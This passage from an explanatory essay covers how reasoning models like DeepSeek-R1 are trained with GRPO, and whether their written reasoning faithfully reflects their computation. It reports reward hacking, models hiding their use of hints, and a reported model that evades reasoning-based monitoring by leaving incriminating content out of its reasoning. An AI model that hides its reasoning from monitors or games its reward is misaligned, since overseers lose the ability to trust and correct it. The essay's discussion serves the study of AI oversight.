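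In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to single tokens and conclude that every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. Because this is true of every possible model, it can't show what any particular model was trained to do. The earlier result that any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward has the same weakness.

### Automatically checked answers

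A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on computer code, so these tasks don't need a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Nobody gave the model examples of good reasoning. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent.

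The learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues had introduced in 2024. It keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. For every question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If the 16 answers are all correct or all wrong, the rewards give no information about which to prefer.

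The mean serves as a baseline. Strictly, a baseline must not depend on the action, but this mean includes the answer's own reward. This only multiplies the average update by 15/16, because subtracting the mean of all 16 rewards is the same as subtracting the mean of the other 15 and then multiplying by 15/16. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It multiplies the update by 2 for a question that the model solves half the time and by 4.1 for one that it solves once in 16 attempts, so very hard and very easy questions get more weight than the plain objective would give them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later versions: Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division to reduce the bias, and DAPO, which discards questions without a single correct answer.

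DeepSeek set the weight of the divergence penalty to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. At that weight, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to that of a wrong one, so the penalty hardly limits which policy training can reach. Such a weak penalty is less risky when a program checks the answers than when a network estimates their quality. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because policies can exploit their errors, a problem known as reward hacking. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, it used preference rewards on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

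### What written reasoning reveals

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which no Atari or Sokoban network does. People can read this text without a probe. The reasoning tokens are the policy's own actions, and they become part of the state from which it computes the answer. This differs from the commentary Lipton described, in which a second model explained the first.

Still, the network may make little use of them. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) writes the policy of a tool-using agent in two stages, in which the model first samples a piece of reasoning y and then an action a. With o for the observation, the overall probability of the action is

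π(a | o) = Σ π(y | o) π(a | o, y)

where the sum runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. If an agent approves a refund with probability 0.9 whatever it has written, the reasoning has no effect on the decision. If the probability is 0.9 after one text and 0.2 after another, the reasoning matters, but it may still leave out something else that mattered.

Rewards for correct answers don't directly favour an accurate account of how the model reached them. A model that works out an answer and one that copies it from a hint in the prompt receive the same reward, even if the second writes a derivation and never mentions the hint. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The added reward doesn't depend on whether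 the text describes the model's computation.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer answers and suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when rechecking its work. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". Accuracy rose as the answers got longer, but counting a word can't show that rechecking changed the answers.

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question and selecting the cases in which it changes the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several measurements of this and related kinds:

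- Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases.
- Young found in 2026 that faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 open-weight models, and that the training method predicted it better than the number of parameters did.
- A 2026 study altered individual reasoning steps and found that steps beyond about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text no longer influenced the answer.
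- Another 2026 study found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

The first two ranges come from different models and tests, so they don't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. The last result is more worrying, because this kind of training made written reasoning so effective. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* concludes that rewarding only correctness encourages unfaithful reasoning. The fall in faithfulness fits that claim but doesn't establish the mechanism.

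Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite this "unfaithfulness". Copying a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A long calculation may require written intermediate steps, in which case the text is more likely to contain what the answer depends on. The hint tests are therefore good evidence that a text can omit an influence, but weaker evidence about texts that a model needs to solve a problem.

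Companies also use written reasoning to monitor their models. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

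The network's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers several times, much as the Sokoban network ran its layers three times before every move. This lets the model do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

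### Words inside the network

Researchers can also search a language model's activations for the missing steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations alters the scores of present and later tokens, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. This gave them one direction in the layer's activations for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing the activations with these directions produces a ranked list of words that the network is disposed to write, now or later. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples.

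In one prompt, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time for the smallest of three models and 70 per cent for the other two.

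The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer 8. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the network uses the intermediate word to compute the answer.

In another experiment, the model chose between two actions, A and B, by replying with one letter. The prompt listed earlier choices, ending with A, and included a statement that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. After "happy", the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A. After "sad", it showed words such as "switch", and the model chose B. When the researchers swapped these internal words between the two prompts, both choices reversed. They had identified the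 strategy behind an action and changed the action by editing that strategy, although the model had written no reasoning.

Their results also support the idea that models use written steps in place of internal ones. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, the model did much worse on mathematics problems it had to answer immediately. The removal hurt performance considerably less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

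The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its lists are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. The word directions active at any one time, typically about 25, never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and much of the network's computation takes place outside them. In one test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations while it read a Spanish passage. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The network must therefore also represent the language in a form that the swap doesn't change, so a concept's absence from the lens doesn't prove that the network isn't using it.
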